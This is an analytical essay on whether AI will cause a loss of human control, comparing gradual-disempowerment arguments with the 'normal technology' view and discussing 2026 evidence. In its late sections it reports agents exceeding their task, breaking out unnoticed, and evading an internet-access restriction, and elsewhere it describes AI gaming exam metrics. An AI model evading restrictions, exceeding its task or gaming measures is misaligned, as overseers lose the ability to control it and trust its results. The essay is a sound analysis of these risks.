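Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. In one experiment, AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. People with AI advice managed 69%, so they would have done better to follow the advice every time. But in a test of identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, AI 73% and the two together 90%. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate. They also did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions.

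As AI improves, more supervisors will be in the position of the people judging hotel reviews, and on an ordinary day their corrections will do harm. The supervisors may still be worth having if they can stop a rare disaster. Suppose a loan officer's mistaken vetoes of an AI system's decisions cost the bank $100,000 a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that the system will do something that costs $50 million. The expected loss from such a disaster is $500,000 a year, so her supervision covers its cost if she would stop the disaster at least one time in five. If she would stop it one time in ten but the bank believes she would stop it eight times in ten, the bank loses money on her supervision and has probably put off buying a better safeguard.

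## From single systems to society as a whole

Losses of control in separate systems add up to a loss of control for society only if people outside them also lose the ability to step in. A bank that overrates its loan officer loses money, and its owners or regulator can then make it change. Outsiders also stepped in over larger failures, when an exchange paused trading during the Flash Crash and aviation regulators changed pilot training after Air France 447.

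Control is harder to define for a society than for a bank. Humanity has no central authority or agreed objectives, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, so nobody can compare results with a target as a thermostat does. The paper defines control at this scale as people's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape their future. By this definition, people can lose control by delegating a little at a time, even when each step makes sense, as Dennett feared.

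### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities and without any AI system seeking power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
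3. If AI supplies the work and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system can cause losses in the others.
6. Together, the losses could leave people permanently unable to command resources or affect outcomes.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have earned about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their work. If workers' share fell from 60% to 10%, the half of national income they lost would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would produce more of what those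 owners wanted.

People could keep their spending power by owning shares in AI companies, or the government could tax the companies and pass the money on. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that either would be enough. Owning property did not stop the English landed aristocracy from losing power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution. Redistribution would shift the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on government payments while the government, relying less on their taxes, would have less need for them to be productive.

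States have expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, while automated forces might not. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their people. But Norway has a large oil income and remains a democracy, so institutions that were strong before the money arrived can survive it.

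Culture has also depended on people to carry ideas, so an idea that badly harms the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits the damage. AI could keep such an idea in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but no one had planned for it to spread.

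*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that a loss of cultural influence is especially hard to resist because culture shapes what people want. People know when they have lost a job or a vote, but they may not feel any loss when their tastes change. This is a serious possibility but difficult to test, since a change that people welcome would look the same whether or not it had reduced their influence.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs, describes one way individual uses of AI could also contribute. If people working with AI produce work that fits human values less well than unaided work, but do it faster or more cheaply, competition will spread that work anyway.

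A numerical example illustrates the fifth claim, that losses spread between systems. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on a scale of 100, and each point lost in the economy causes a loss of half a point in politics, and vice versa. The losses reinforce each other until people have lost about 13 points in the economy and 7 in politics. If each point lost causes a further loss of 0.9 points instead, the same initial loss grows to about 53 points in the economy and 47 in politics.

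Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this kind of scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that it shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually organise against changes that threaten them. In the example, if voters won back half a point through new laws for each point of economic loss, the total loss would be under 7 points.

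Kulveit and colleagues discuss opposition but expect AI to weaken it. Employers could use AI to replace strikers, and the police could use it to predict protests and stop them early. Their argument is therefore strongest late in the process, while Jedlička's is strongest early, when workers and voters still have something to bargain with. However, Jedlička thinks opposition could itself be disruptive, and that the worst disruption may come from conflict over AI that people expect but that has not yet arrived.

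### Slow drift and sudden collapse

A society could also decline slowly and then collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. On the "decisive" route, a single event, such as a takeover by an extremely capable AI system, causes the catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of trust weaken society until it is destroyed by an event it could once have survived.

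Suppose shocks larger than size x strike a society on average 1/x times a year. If the society can absorb shocks up to size 100, it faces one it can't absorb about once a century. If smaller harms have reduced that limit to 10, it faces one about once a decade. The shocks have not changed, so an investigator who studied only the last shock would miss most of the cause.

Kasirzadeh's route ends in a collapse that everybody can see. Kulveit and colleagues' route can have a milder outcome, in which growth is fast, crime is low and public services work well while people's influence shrinks. A government that watched for rising numbers of breakdowns might detect the first kind of decline but miss the second.

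The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning will make people much better at achieving goals they can measure than goals they cannot. Suppose a school lets an AI system plan its lessons and judges it by exam marks. At first the marks rise because the teaching improves. Once the easy improvements run out, the system can raise marks further by drilling pupils on likely questions, and the school's figures still look excellent. Wiener's bottle factory failed in the same way because its owner measured bottles rather than sales.

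Schools taught to the test long before AI, and people have sometimes noticed such problems and fixed them. AI may also help measure things that used to be hard to quantify, as with the ECB's indicator of financial risk, though Goodhart's law applies to new measures too. Christiano also thinks training could produce AI systems that try to gain influence for themselves, which could turn a slow decline into a sudden one.

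### The case that institutions will adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and organisations to keep control. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and the slower process of people and firms changing how they work. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the invention of methods.

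After Thomas Edison opened his first power station, nearly 40 years passed before electricity clearly raised productivity. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they gained much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness.

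Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond, as when regulators introduced new limits on trading after the Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. Their main advice to governments is to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that nobody can foresee AI's effects on society. Most observers did not expect the harm some people suffered from chatbot companions, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept much of the second premise, that AI makes outcomes harder to predict, but deny that this must reduce control.

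Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, questions whether anyone had the control that people fear losing. In an essay for the Internet Governance Project, he distinguishes three orders of control. In the first, an individual or a machine pursues its own purpose, as when a person eats or a missile follows its target. In the second, markets, laws and languages coordinate many individuals without any one person directing them. In the third, public policy corrects the results when enough people object and political institutions let them act together.

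Mueller sees AI as a recent addition to the second of these, which has governed people for centuries. This usefully corrects the idea that each person used to control the economy and is now losing that control. But he also argues that AI cannot escape human control, because people set its objectives and can switch it off. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents went beyond their task, and the off switch was no help until somebody noticed. Mueller could fairly reply that OpenAI was still responsible, but a company can be responsible for a system it is failing to control.

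His account also leaves Kulveit and colleagues' main question open. Markets have served people partly because people did most of the buying, selling and working in them. If AI agents took over most of this, prices would still coordinate decisions, but perhaps towards results that fewer people wanted.

### Where the two sides disagree

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor say that change can be slow without being normal. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier inventions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* adds that Narayanan and Kapoor seem to expect that, over a few decades, AI will become able to replace people in much of what they do, and argues that if so, "normal" is the wrong word.

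Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they are describing only the period for which anyone can usefully plan. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories, but not for computers. They expect people replaced by machines to move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. Kulveit and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complicated ones, but AI may be able to do those too.

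The two sides are therefore partly discussing different periods. Adoption could be as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect and still end in the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Institutions would have 40 years to respond instead of 10, but Kulveit and colleagues think competition would stop them from using that time, because firms and countries that keep people in charge would fall behind those that don't.

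Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claim about speed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that slow adoption protects jobs but not computer networks, because an attacker can use a new AI model without reorganising a company first. Protection from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

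They still prefer resilience to restrictions on who may have powerful AI, because restrictions rely on a single barrier and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They also note that defenders have coped before with tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, partly by using the same tools. But they admit that American governments have invested too little in resilience and are bad at the patient policymaking it requires, so their optimism about institutions depends on a change they do not claim has happened.

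### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the US Census Bureau's business survey. At that pace, half would be using it by early 2031, which fits the prediction of slow adoption. But the survey counts a firm that uses AI to tidy up e-mails the same as one that lets AI set its prices, so it is a poor measure of how many decisions people have handed over.

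Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported much faster change inside its own business. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. An AI company can also adopt AI unusually easily, because its staff know the technology and already work on computers.

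For Narayanan and Kapoor, the Anthropic figure concerns the invention of AI, which they think can speed up without the rest of society adopting it faster. A supporter of Kulveit and colleagues would see it as an example of how quickly a firm hands over work once AI is good enough and competitors are doing the same. Neither figure measures who sets the work's goals. People could choose every goal even if Claude led a quarter of the research, and Claude could suggest the goals even for research that people mostly led.

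The pauses in training are more direct evidence about control. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks because of the July incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Thairath (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Anthropic said in a post that month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

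On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI paused training again, this time more widely.

A supporter of Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that both companies stopped, even though they were competing with each other and the rest of the industry. Resilience required them only to respond to the incidents, not to predict them. The pauses also support Jedlička, because they are a case of feedback that slowed AI down. Outside the companies, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August, urging them to stop developing AI and arguing that they were losing control of it.

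A supporter of Kulveit and colleagues can answer that the companies stopped only after incidents they had not foreseen. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI did not notice its models breaking out at the time, and that it slowed only selected high-risk work. An outside executive quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said that researchers had found the problem to be older and more widespread than they first thought. That account is second-hand, but the September incident also suggests that the August repairs were not enough. The companies themselves decided when to stop and resume, and Sanders could only make requests.

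Both readings fit the facts, but the pauses were an easy test of control. Hospitals and payment systems did not depend on the unfinished models, so stopping mainly hurt the developers. Switching off a model that thousands of firms used every day would be much harder.

The July incident also counts against a central claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not while they develop it. The agents involved were still being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet counts as deployment, but then deployment can begin before customers, regulators or courts have had a chance to shape it.

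### Telling delegation from loss of control

People who delegate a decision can take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. To tell whether a society is delegating or losing control, we therefore need to know whether it can reverse a decision, how difficult or damaging that would be, and who can do it.

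Suppose a city lets an AI system run its bus timetable. In the first year, the old planners still work there and could take over again within a week. Ten years later they have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the timetable changes every hour. Going back would mean two years of bad service. If the council can order the return to human planning and withstand the disruption, the city has still only delegated the job, but taking it back has become harder without anyone deciding that it should. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be common, because people stop learning skills that they think AI will soon make unnecessary.

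Who can reverse the decision matters as much as the price of reversing it. If only the software company can reverse it, people are still in control, but not the people who ride the buses or elect the council. People who benefit from the new arrangement may also oppose a reversal. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Christiano described a point at which people could no longer roll back the changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would not want them to.

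Firms acting separately can also be unable to reverse a decision that they could easily reverse together. Suppose AI lets every haulage firm cut its prices by 10%. If only one firm gives up AI, it must charge about 11% more than its rivals and loses its customers. If a law made every firm give it up, customers would pay about 11% more and all the firms could stay in business. Society therefore still controls the decision after each firm has lost control of it, as long as the government can pass and enforce such a law.

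This is why the state matters most in the dispute. Mueller relies on public policy to correct what markets do, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on it to build resilience. If governments came to depend on AI companies for their income, administration and defence, they would find it harder to correct those companies. Competition between countries is a more immediate difficulty. A country that gives up AI while others keep it is in the same position as the haulage firm. There is no world government to pass a law for all countries, so they would need a treaty that each could trust the others to keep.

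Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These measures would show how much people had delegated to AI, but not whether they could take it back. A government could test that by having hospitals, banks and its own offices run without AI for one day each year and publishing how much worse they performed. If the results got worse every year, people would be warned while they could still manage without AI. There is no such test for culture, because people whose wishes had changed would not see anything to reverse.
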